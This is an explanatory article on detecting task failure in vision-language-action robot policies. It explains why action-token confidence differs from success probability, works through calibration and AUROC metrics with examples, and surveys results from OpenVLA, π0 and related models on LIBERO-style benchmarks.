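# Detecting failure in vision-language-action models: when confident actions do not mean task success

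## How vision-language-action models act, and how their failures are scored

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the coaster", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers start with a vision-language model, which already links pictures to text, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The trained network is the robot's policy, the rule that chooses an action for each observation. One VLA can attempt many tasks, including some it had no demonstrations of, but it often fails in unfamiliar settings. Failure-detection researchers try to catch these failures while the robot is still moving, so that it can stop, back up or ask a person for help.

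Training teaches a VLA to predict a demonstrator's next movement, so the model's confidence, an obvious place to look for a warning of failure, applies to that prediction. How sure the policy is of its next movement (action-level confidence) differs from the chance that the whole attempt will succeed (success probability). What action-level confidence means also depends on how the network produces movements, which VLAs do in two main ways.

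### From an image to a movement

The older design represents a movement as a short string of tokens, the units a language model uses for text. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a seven-billion-parameter model of the same name, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. At each step, the model receives one camera image and the instruction. Two vision encoders turn the image into a list of vectors, a small projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model (Llama 2) produces seven tokens. Each token stands for one dimension of the action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The token selects one of 256 bins that span the dimension's usual range. The robot carries out this small action, the camera takes a new picture, and the computation repeats, about six times a second on a single RTX 4090 graphics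 card.

The model assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins in every dimension, so its output already includes a measure of confidence. For example, a probability of 0.97 for the chosen gripper bin can be read as high confidence in that gripper action.

The newer design produces a stretch of continuous movement at once, called an action chunk. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attaches a smaller network, the action expert, to a vision-language backbone of three billion parameters. The backbone processes two or three camera images and the instruction. The action expert, which also receives the robot's joint angles, then generates 50 future actions by flow matching. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns them into a movement in ten small steps, each in the direction given by a learned velocity field. Different starting noise can produce a different chunk from the same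 images, and the procedure does not output a probability for the chunk. A replanning step, from images to finished chunk, takes 73 milliseconds on an RTX 4090.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar arrangement, with chunks of 16 actions and four shifts. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) that the field has largely converged on a pretrained backbone with a flow-matching head. Some newer systems are world-action models, which predict future images along with actions. Models can also produce chunks without flow matching. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an output layer that computes a chunk of continuous actions directly, so it has no token probabilities and no starting noise to vary.

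The chunk horizon H is the number of actions in a chunk, and H′ (H′ ≤ H) is the number the robot executes before the policy predicts again. With H = 6 and H′ = 4, for example, the policy predicts actions for times 0 to 5 at time 0, and the robot executes those for times 0 to 3. At time 4 the policy predicts actions for times 4 to 9, so times 4 and 5 now have two predictions, one from the old image and one from the new. A large difference between them means that the plan has changed. In general, consecutive chunks overlap by H − H′ actions. OpenVLA has H = H′ = 1, so its chunks do not overlap.

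The robot moves without camera feedback between replanning steps. Black and colleagues ran most of their robots at 50 actions a second and executed 25 actions per chunk, so these robots moved for half a second before using a new image. The slower arms moved for 0.8 seconds. If an object slips out of the gripper just after an image is taken, the arm still completes the old plan.

In both designs, a failure detector can use the model's internal activations as well as its outputs. At each replanning step, every layer computes a vector of activations, called its hidden state, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to detect signs of failure in it. *SAFE* (2025), a widely used failure detector for VLAs, uses the final layer's hidden state, just before the model converts it into token probabilities or a velocity field.

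### What counts as a failure

Researchers usually give each rollout, or recorded attempt at a task, a single binary label. *SAFE* uses 1 if the robot fails the task and 0 if it succeeds, so annotators don't have to mark when the attempt went wrong. (Papers on calibration tend to use 1 for success instead.) In simulation, the software assigns the label. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an episode ends as soon as it passes the success check or reaches the step limit. Failed rollouts therefore run to the limit while successful ones stop early, so a rollout's length alone can reveal its label.

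On real robots, people judge whether each trial succeeded, and this binary label can hide how far the robot got. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several VLAs try to close a laptop 25 times each. The model π0.5, a successor of π0, brought the lid nearly shut in all 25 trials but completed the task in only 17. Another model, G0.5, touched the lid and began to lower it in every trial but got it halfway down only once. A lid left slightly open and a lid barely moved both count as failures, although a detector would have much more evidence of failure in the second case.

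Four simulated benchmarks supply most of the rollouts in this field:

- LIBERO is a collection of tabletop tasks in four suites, of which the hardest, LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long), has ten tasks with several stages.
- LIBERO-Plus, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and sensor noise.
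- RoboCasa covers household tasks in simulated kitchens, from single actions to multi-stage jobs such as preparing coffee, and *RoboCasa365* (2026) is its current, larger version.
- SimplerEnv recreates the scenes of well-known real-robot datasets, with the aim that results in simulation track results on the physical robots.

### Scoring a detector

A failure detector gives a running failure score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. To compare detectors, evaluators have to condense each rollout's scores into one number, such as the highest score reached. The ten rollouts below are invented and have a time limit of 40 replanning steps.

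| Rollout | Outcome | Highest failure score | First step above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | 0.9 | 10 |
| B | failure | 0.8 | 20 |
| C | success | 0.7 | 12 |
| D | failure | 0.6 | 36 |
| E | success | 0.4 | none |
| F | failure | 0.3 | none |
| G | success | 0.2 | none |
| H | success | 0.2 | none |
| I | success | 0.1 | none |
| J | success | 0.1 | none |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches three of the four failures (A, B and D), a true positive rate of 75%. It also raises a false alarm on one of the six successes (C), a false positive rate of 17%. With a threshold of 0.25, it would catch the fourth failure, F, but it would also raise a false alarm on E, doubling the false positive rate to 33%.

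AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one failure and one success in which the failure has the higher score. Here, the failure scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Detection time is the time of the first alarm, as a fraction of the rollout's length. For A, B and D it is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, which averages 0.55. The detector never raises an alarm for F, and if the evaluator counts F as 1, the average rises to 0.66. Two papers can therefore report different averages just because they treat missed failures differently.

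The remaining two measures show how accurate the scores are as probabilities. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call a policy calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the attempts for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If we treat each score in the table as a probability of failure, the stated probability of success is one minus the score. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the rollouts into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and observed success across the bins. With two bins of five, rollouts A to E have an average stated probability of 32% and an actual success rate of 40%, while F to J have 82% and 80%. The gaps are 8 and 2 points, so the ECE is 0.05. Ten rollouts are too few for a reliable ECE, but the calculation is the same with a thousand. The Brier score, which needs no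 bins, is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. It is 0.145 for these rollouts, compared with 0 for perfect predictions and 0.24 for stating 60% every time.

A good AUROC does not guarantee a good ECE, or vice versa. Halving every score in the table keeps the ranking the same, so AUROC remains 0.875, but ECE rises from 0.05 to about 0.19. A detector that gave all ten rollouts a 60% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, since six of them succeed, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

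### Recognition, early warning and success probability

Papers on failure detection often conflate three tasks that require different evidence. Recognition means identifying a failure that has already happened, such as a pot lying on the floor. Early warning means signaling a failure while someone could still rescue the attempt. Stating a success probability means giving a number that matches how often such attempts succeed, possibly before the robot has moved.

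The main illustration in *SAFE* shows a failure being recognized as it happens. It plots the hidden states of a rollout in which the robot drops a pot. The states stay away from the region typical of failures while the attempt goes normally, and enter it when the pot falls. An alarm at that point lets the robot stop before it does more harm, but comes too late to save the grasp. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that its own detector raises alarms before a failure is visible, and describes SAFE as unable to detect a failure until it occurs. Because that description comes from a competitor, it needs checking with a test that can distinguish predicting a failure from recognizing one.

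An AUROC computed over whole rollouts cannot show whether a detector gives early warning, because a score that jumps in the last second counts as much as one that rises at the start. Huang and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC from only the first quarter of each rollout. This is a better test of early warning, but it is still imperfect. If a robot knocks over the cup in its second movement, it has failed well within the first quarter, and a detector that reacts to the spill will appear to have predicted it. Distinguishing prediction from reaction requires someone to mark when each failure began, which the single success-or-failure label does not record.

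A success probability must also match how often the policy succeeds. One version of SAFE adds up its outputs over time, so its score can climb far above 1. The score can still be used for ranking or to trigger an alarm, but it can't be read as a probability. Zollo and Zemel mostly measure the policy's confidence before the first action, when there is no failure to recognise yet, and test it with ECE and the Brier score.

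### How often strong models fail

Failures have become rare on LIBERO. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released systems (four VLAs and two world-action models) and found average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%. With only two to four failures per hundred attempts, researchers working on failure detectors have little to learn from.

Small changes to the scene make the models fail again. Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 85.3% for π0.5 and 75.1% for GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Plus, excluding changes in wording. GR00T N1.7's rate fell to 38.4% when only the robot's starting pose changed. Older models did far worse, with Fei and colleagues finding that π0 dropped from 94.2% to 6.6% under the same kind of change. The gap between ordinary and altered tasks is narrowing, and a world-action model in *E0.5* (2026), trained on ordinary LIBERO data, succeeded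 on 88.8% of all 10,030 altered tasks.

Robot policies fail more often on harder tasks. On the public RoboCasa365 leaderboard, as listed in *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), π0.5 succeeds in 16.9% of attempts overall but in 1.2% of attempts at multi-stage tasks absent from its training. A newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, reaches 57.4% overall. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 62.6% for a world-action model after fine-tuning on the target tasks. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks in July 2026. The best policy reached 8.8%, compared with 76% for expert humans operating the same simulated robot. By September, a system in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) had reached 35.7% with no training on the tasks and 47.2% with a single demonstration. General-purpose AI models now outperform dedicated robot policies on some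 tests. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark where the best listed robot policy reaches 42.9%.

The largest recent trial on physical robots is RoboColosseum, which ran in September and October 2026 in homes, offices, factories and other everyday places. Nguyen and colleagues compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on tasks that local evaluators made up on the spot. Without task-specific training, no system exceeded 13% success in any task category. Success was 30.7% on the tasks evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. After 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 did much better, succeeding in 84% of trials on a single-arm Franka robot and 93.6% on a two-armed one. With the same number of demonstrations, no VLA completed a single trial on a walking humanoid.

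## Why a confident action can belong to a failing attempt

A VLA learns only to reproduce demonstrators' movements, so its training objective does not account for whether its own attempts succeed or fail. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, calls this a training mismatch and notes that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp.

### Two quantities that need not agree

*VLS* (2026) gives the usual training objective for a policy that predicts action chunks. Let o be the observation, l the instruction and a the demonstrated chunk. Training adjusts the policy π to maximize the average, over all demonstrations, of

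log π(a | o, l)

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the optimal π(a | o, l) equals how often demonstrators chose action a in that situation. A flow-matching head minimizes squared error on velocities instead, but its optimum gives the same distribution. So even a perfectly trained policy's confidence reflects how much the demonstrators agreed.

The success probability depends on what happens next. Let h be the history of the attempt so far, including the instruction, and let Y be 1 if the attempt ends in success and 0 if it fails. Then

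V(h) = P(Y = 1 | h, the robot continues with π)

Reinforcement-learning researchers call V the value function. A related function, Q(h, a), is the chance of success if the robot takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The two are linked by an average over the possible actions:

V(h) = Σ π(a | h) × Q(h, a)

The policy's probabilities at this step are only the weights in the average that gives V. The Q values depend on the physics of the scene, the policy's later actions and the rule for judging success. The same weights give a V of 1 if every Q value is 1 and a V of 0 if every Q value is 0, so confidence does not determine V. V does not determine confidence either, because any weights give a V of 1 if every action leads to success.

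Suppose a robot has to put a red mug on a shelf, and take its confidence to be the probability of its most likely grasp. All four combinations can occur:

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence near 1 | There is one sensible grasp on the red mug | The policy misreads the instruction and reaches for the blue mug |
| Confidence 0.5 | There are two equally good grasps on the red mug | There are two possible grasps, and the mug slips out of both |

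If the policy splits its probability evenly between two grasps that both succeed, its chance of success is V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it instead puts 0.99 on the blue mug, which is the wrong object, V is at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. An alarm triggered by low confidence would stop the first attempt and let the second continue.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in which the policy copies the expert perfectly. The first action guarantees success. At the second step, the expert picks at random between two actions, neither of which affects the outcome. The policy correctly gives each action a probability of 0.5, matching the expert's behavior, even though success is certain. Something similar would happen on a robot if demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random while the arm moved.

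They also prove that the value function is the best success predictor under the Brier score. For a given history, the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average outcome of attempts with that history, which is the success probability. Calibrating a success estimate therefore requires rollouts with known outcomes, because labels for the correct action at each step are not enough.

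### Routes to confident failure

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) distinguish erratic failures, in which successive plans conflict, from failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing. The second kind can arise in several ways.

A policy can act confidently and still fail because it misread the instruction. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that should have turned off one burner but turned on a different one. The paper's uncertainty score, which measures how much the path from noise to action bends, stayed low. The paper attributes the error to the vision-language backbone. On this account, the flow-matching head received a wrong interpretation of the task and easily converted it into movement, so drawing more samples from the head would probably not have exposed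 the mistake.

That was a single episode, but fluent execution of the wrong task is common. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on 381 altered scenes and instructions. In 69% of these rollouts, the robot carried out the original task, another task from its training, or a mixture. Its movement became incoherent in only 4%. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, for example, the policy could neatly put a bowl there instead, as it had in training. Fei and colleagues found the same behavior when they changed the target object named in LIBERO instructions. The models tended to go for the original object, and success fell almost to zero. Neither group measured confidence in these tests, so the smooth movement is only indirect evidence of it.

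*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary imitation training cannot rule this behavior out. Once the arm in a demonstration is well on its way to the soup can, the robot's state already shows which task is under way, so the instruction adds no information. Any policy could therefore have a "deaf" copy that, in such states, ignores the instruction and does whatever task the state suggests. The two policies act identically on the demonstrations, so their training losses are the same. They can differ only when the instruction conflicts with what the robot seems to be doing. The deaf copy then continues the old task as confidently as if the instruction had asked for it.

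Trained policies come close to this. Li and colleagues told π0.5 to fetch alphabet soup and then, during the reach, to fetch salad dressing instead. When the change came at step 8, the robot followed the new instruction in 7 of 10 trials. When it came at step 16, the robot followed it in one trial and delivered the soup in seven. In a larger test with late changes between two identical bowls, 72% of runs completed the old task and 27% froze. A freeze is easy to see, but a run that completes the old task looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the new instruction.

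A mistake earlier in the attempt can have a similar effect. If the robot has smashed the only glass, Q is 0 for every action, however sure the policy is of the next one. Many other errors can be corrected, but the attempt still fails if the policy carries on without correcting them. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao et al., 2026) describes policies that miss an object and then move the empty gripper to the destination. Peng and colleagues suggest that these policies rely too much on the arm's position, which matches successful demonstrations even when the gripper is empty, and that they were trained on few examples of retries. Adding force sensing to detect the empty gripper, and separate policies for grasping, carrying and retrying, raised π0.5's success rate on a suction-gripper version of LIBERO from 85.9% to 92.4%. Some of that gain may come from splitting the task into stages, so it isn't an exact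 measure of how many failed grasps the robot could have recovered from.

Earlier errors do sometimes make the policy less confident. In one of Rao and colleagues' rollouts, their uncertainty score rose sharply when a pitcher slipped from the gripper.

Other policies do retry, but often without making progress. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran π0.5 through 80 trials on a cheap robot arm. It failed 35 of them, and 32 of those failures included repetitive movements that made no real progress. It recovered from only 8 of 26 failure events. *VLCP* (2026) reports that another model, VLA-0, typically stalls or repeats the same error once a failure starts, such as grasping just behind the object each time. Part of the reason may be that many VLAs act on current images and keep no record of previous attempts. After a miss, the scene can look much as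 it did before, so the policy may choose the same grasp again. Retrying helps if each miss was bad luck, but not if the policy consistently misjudges where the object is.

In precise tasks, the error that causes failure can be too small to show up in any measure of confidence. Rao and colleagues give the examples of pressing a small microwave button and fitting a lid on a blender, where the changes in their score that signal failure can be lost in noise. If a button tolerates an error of 2 millimeters and the sampled movements all land within 1 millimeter of each other, the samples agree closely but can still all be 3 millimeters off target. Yu and Qiu's results show how much tolerance matters, since the same model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials at moving a pen from left to right but in 13 of 20 at putting a pen in a holder.

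A policy won't necessarily be less confident in a scene unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero. These networks are linear within each region of the input space. Far enough from the training data in a given direction, the input stays in one region, and the gap between the top class's score and the others typically keeps growing, so the top probability approaches 1. The result does not apply directly to VLAs, because their architectures are more complicated and image pixel values are bounded, but it is a reason not to assume that confidence falls with distance from the training data.

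The evidence from robots is mixed. According to *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025), VLAs in unfamiliar scenes keep moving the hand along memorized paths, but Rao and colleagues show that π0.5's sampled actions vary widely in unfamiliar conditions. A model may repeat a memorized movement when a scene resembles one from training, but have no movement to repeat when the scene is less familiar.

### How small errors accumulate

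A policy can also fail often while getting nearly every decision right. Suppose an attempt takes 50 decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any error makes the attempt fail. The chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A robot that replans every half second makes 50 decisions in 25 seconds.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never recovers from them. If the robot repairs nine errors out of ten, each decision is effectively 99.9% safe and the success rate rises to about 95%. If all the errors have one cause, such as a knocked camera that ruins every decision in 1% of attempts, the success rate is 99%. Dependence between errors can also lower the success rate, because an otherwise harmless slip can move the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where the next decision is less than 99% safe.

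Imitation-learning theory has a classic result about this last problem. If a policy errs at a rate ε over T decisions, the chance of at least one error is at most εT. Each error can spoil up to T steps, so the total loss can grow as εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. When only final success counts, the policy can lose only one reward, so the bound is εT. In the example above, the bound is 50 percentage points and the actual loss is 39.

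More recent work finds that long tasks are not always so difficult. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with T. Their result requires a likelihood-based loss like the one above, a fixed total reward, and a suitably limited class of policies that includes the expert's. For continuous control, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that errors can compound exponentially for some simple policy classes, but proves that they compound only linearly under certain stability conditions. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions to execute before replanning only with 100 demonstrations, the smallest dataset tested.

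Foster and colleagues also discuss recoverability, the largest loss in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. A missed grasp usually causes little loss by this measure, because a person would try again. But the robot's probability of success depends on what its own policy does next, and the policies that Peng and colleagues describe moved the empty gripper away.

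### Why confidence and success might still go together

Zollo and Zemel argue that a policy's confidence in its actions can still be linked to task success when the policy repeatedly acts and observes the result. In familiar states, the policy tends to be confident and also tends to succeed. Low confidence can come from ambiguity, an unusual scene or trouble with perception, all of which make failure more likely. They treat this link as a hypothesis to test.

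*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this argument explicit by assuming that, when two attempts at the same instruction are at the same stage, the one in the kind of state that successful runs pass through more often is at least as likely to succeed. The stage matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

An alarm based on action-level confidence needs familiarity to go with success, and it also needs confidence to fall when the situation is less familiar. The second condition fails when a model confidently repeats a memorized path in a new scene. Any measure of familiarity must also include the details that decide the outcome. For example, an arm in a normal carrying position should not count as familiar if the mug is still on the table.

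Hesitation is a useful sign of failure only if harmless hesitation is also rare enough. As an invented example, two settings each have 100 attempts, 70 confident and 30 hesitant. In setting A, hesitation comes mostly from unfamiliar scenes. In setting B, it comes mostly from a choice between good grasps, and the model has misread the instruction in many of the confident attempts.

| | A: successes | A: failures | B: successes | B: failures |
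|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 66 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| Hesitant | 12 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

In setting A, 60% of hesitant attempts fail, compared with 6% of confident ones. Low confidence predicts failure well there, with an AUROC of 0.83 if ties count as half. In setting B, hesitant attempts fail less often than confident ones (20% compared with 29%), and the AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A detector tuned in setting A would give misleading results in setting B, even though the policy hesitates equally often in both.

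Real policies can resemble setting B. Godwin also measured an AUROC of 0.45 for OpenVLA's unmodified confidence on LIBERO-10. But Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that action probabilities can become competitive predictors of success once fitted to attempts with known outcomes.

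## Tests of action-token probabilities against task outcomes

Models that output discrete action tokens assign a probability to every action, so researchers can compare the models' confidence directly with task outcomes. For some models and tasks, confidence is fairly close to the overall success rate. The raw probabilities are much less reliable for predicting which attempts will fail.

### Confidence before the first movement

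Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of an action's tokens into one number. If p_d(k) is the probability of bin k in action dimension d, and there are D dimensions, the confidence is

c = (1/D) Σ_d max_k p_d(k)

For example, if OpenVLA gives its chosen bins a probability of 0.9 in six dimensions and 0.2 in the seventh, its confidence c, the mean of the seven, is 0.8. The model's probability for the full action is only about 0.11 (0.9⁶ × 0.2), so c is a score between 0 and 1 rather than the probability of the action. Only testing can show whether c matches the chance of task success.

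They tested four models. OpenVLA and MolmoAct predict tokens for each dimension of the movement. UniVLA picks four codes from a codebook of 16, which a decoder turns into a movement, and NORA predicts a compressed action chunk. Each model attempted all four LIBERO suites. Spatial varies where objects are, Object varies which object to move, Goal varies what to do, and LIBERO-10 has long tasks. Compressed 8-bit and 4-bit versions of OpenVLA attempted the first three suites, which makes 22 pairs of model and suite. Each pair had 500 trials, from ten tasks with 50 starting layouts each. The table gives the success rate and then the ECE, calculated from confidence before the first movement.

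| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88.0%, 0.060 | 93.6%, 0.046 | 96.2%, 0.082 | 96.0%, 0.210 |
| Spatial | 82.8%, 0.088 | 86.0%, 0.113 | 97.2%, 0.162 | 89.4%, 0.099 |
| Goal | 75.8%, 0.151 | 84.6%, 0.129 | 95.8%, 0.116 | 88.0%, 0.065 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53.2%, 0.381 | 77.2%, 0.175 | 93.2%, 0.134 | 67.4%, 0.184 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct are better calibrated on the task suites where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA show no clear pattern, and NORA is worst calibrated on its best suite. Zollo and Zemel suggest that probability matches success more closely when models train on tokens for individual action dimensions than when they train on latent or compressed codes. This is a conjecture, since each model was tested on only four suites and UniVLA's success rates span four percentage points.

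Calibration error can come from overconfidence or underconfidence. On Spatial, UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of trials. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 points of its 16.2-point calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence.

By Brier score, however, the model's confidence did worse in all 22 pairs than a constant forecast equal to the suite's success rate. OpenVLA's confidence scored 0.150 on Spatial, compared with 0.142 for the constant forecast, and 0.398 on LIBERO-10, compared with 0.249. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody knows the success rate in advance. Zollo and Zemel ran a fairer one by replacing each confidence with the average confidence for that model and suite. The Brier score generally changed little, so the model's confidence in a particular attempt added little information beyond its average.

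### Correcting the stated confidence

Part of the error comes from wording. A model may be more confident when told to "grab the mug" than to "pick up the coffee cup". Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction, computed the confidence c_i for each, and averaged them:

c_ensemble = (1/20) Σ_i c_i

The robot still follows the original instruction. This prompt ensemble cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. ECE barely changed for the other three models, which were tested only on Spatial. Brier scores improved much less than ECE did, and OpenVLA's fell from 0.150 to 0.145 on Spatial.

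Rephrasing the instruction also changed the actions OpenVLA proposed. All six motion tokens matched those for the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, although the movements were usually similar and the gripper command was almost always the same. The ensemble therefore averages confidence in movements that often differ slightly from the one the robot carries out.

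Another correction uses attempts with known outcomes. Platt scaling replaces c with

g(c) = σ(αc + β)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are fitted to past outcomes. A single pair of values may not suit every dimension, since ECE differed by a factor of up to two between dimensions. Action-wise Platt scaling fits a separate pair for each one and then averages:

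c_scaled = (1/D) Σ_d σ(α_d max_k p_d(k) + β_d)

Zollo and Zemel fitted the corrections on 20% of the trials and tested them on the rest, over 1,000 random splits. Action-wise Platt scaling consistently had a lower expected calibration error than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases.

Ordinary Platt scaling with a positive α does not change how a failure detector ranks attempts by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. The action-wise version can change the ranking because it alters how much each dimension counts, but the study measured calibration error, not AUROC.

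### Good calibration without useful ranking

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and 80 succeed. The table compares three invented ways of forecasting success.

| Stated chance of success | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every attempt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 for each success, 0.2 for each failure | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 for 80 attempts (72 succeed), 0.4 for 20 attempts (8 succeed) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

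Only the forecasts in the last row are both calibrated and informative, and they have the best Brier score.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a standard decomposition that explains why. Let F be the forecast and η(F) the actual success rate among attempts that receive that forecast. Then

Brier score = E[(F − η(F))²] + E[η(F)(1 − η(F))]

The first term is calibration error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains among attempts with the same forecast. The second term shrinks when the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. For the three rows, the sums are 0 + 0.16, 0.40 + 0 and 0 + 0.12.

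Zollo and Zemel also tried using the highest token probability as the confidence, instead of the average. Across the four suites, this gave UniVLA an ECE of 0.049, much better than the 0.123 from averaging. But the highest of several token probabilities is nearly always close to 1. Because UniVLA succeeds in about 96% of trials, a constant confidence of 100% would have given an even lower ECE of 0.044.

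A model can have a low ECE and still rank failures poorly, which helps to reconcile these results with the baselines in *SAFE*. That study ranked OpenVLA's attempts using four scores based on token probabilities or entropy, and found AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54, close to guessing. It used only LIBERO-10, while Zollo and Zemel's low ECEs for OpenVLA came from the other suites. Their ECE for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 was 0.381, so both studies found poor results there. SAFE also took the highest failure score up to the length of each task's shortest rollout, so it included evidence from well after the first movement.

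The same score on the same model can perform very differently across task suites. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, averaged OpenVLA's token entropy over whole rollouts. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one bin and highest when the bins are equally likely. The AUROC was 0.845 on Spatial, 0.641 on Goal, 0.542 on Object and 0.468 on LIBERO-10. The Spatial result shows that raw token probabilities can sometimes rank failures well, though a whole-rollout average includes the robot's actions after it had failed. Performance also varies by model. The same four scores in SAFE had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for π0-FAST, a token-based relative of π0, on tasks held out from detector training.

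### Confidence during an attempt

A policy's first image may not show how hard the grasp will be, so Zollo and Zemel tracked confidence throughout each attempt, for OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then leveled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be largest around the middle. UniVLA showed a similar rise and fall. Zollo and Zemel attribute the late decline to irreversible errors, after which the policy may still have high confidence in its next movement.

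"Halfway" here means half of the attempt's eventual length, which a robot can't know in advance. If a successful attempt takes 100 steps and a failed one runs to a limit of 220, the analysis compares step 50 of the first with step 110 of the second, when the failing robot may already have been stuck for some time. Part of the improvement towards mid-task could therefore come from measuring failures later than successes, and an alarm on a running robot might improve less.

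Zollo and Zemel also averaged confidence over all steps so far. With this averaging, the Brier score improved throughout the attempt, while ECE generally got worse. Averaging gave failed attempts relatively lower confidence but squeezed the scores into a narrow range. Near the end, almost all of the attempts with the lowest scores failed, but their confidence was still high.

They considered stopping the robot when its confidence fell into the lowest 10% for that point in the task and the gripper was near an object. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped before the robot knocked the bottle over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another, confidence dropped during a grasp, but the robot went on to succeed. These are selected examples, with no count of false alarms.

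### Brief uncertainty in a long rollout

Tang and colleagues blame the poor result on LIBERO-10 on what they call the averaging trap. A failing robot may be uncertain for only a few seconds, and averaging over hundreds of ordinary steps hides the spike. Suppose a failed rollout of 500 steps has an entropy of 3 for 20 steps and 1 for the rest, giving an average of 1.08. A successful rollout with a steady entropy of 1.1 would look more uncertain.

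Their remedy is to average entropy within a sliding window and use the highest window average as the rollout's score:

S = max_t (1/w) Σ e_k, for k from t to t + w − 1

Here e_k is the entropy at step k, averaged over the seven action dimensions, and w is the window length. With a window of 70 steps, the failed rollout in the example scores 1.57 and the successful one 1.1, so the ranking is now correct.

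They then give more weight to uncertainty that coincides with shaky movement. If a dimension's command changes sign from one step to the next, such as from left to right, its entropy is multiplied by a weight α. Otherwise it is multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.9, uncertainty during a reversal counts nine times as much. Finally, an automated search chooses the window, α and a separate weight for each action dimension to maximize AUROC on half the rollouts. The other half gave these AUROCs:

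| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the rollout | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Motion weighting alone | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Highest window with motion weighting | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| The same, with weights from the search | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the window. AUROC on LIBERO-10 was best with windows of about 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, and using the single most uncertain step did worse than the plain average. Successful robots also have brief moments of high entropy while handling objects, so a high reading seems to be informative only when it persists.

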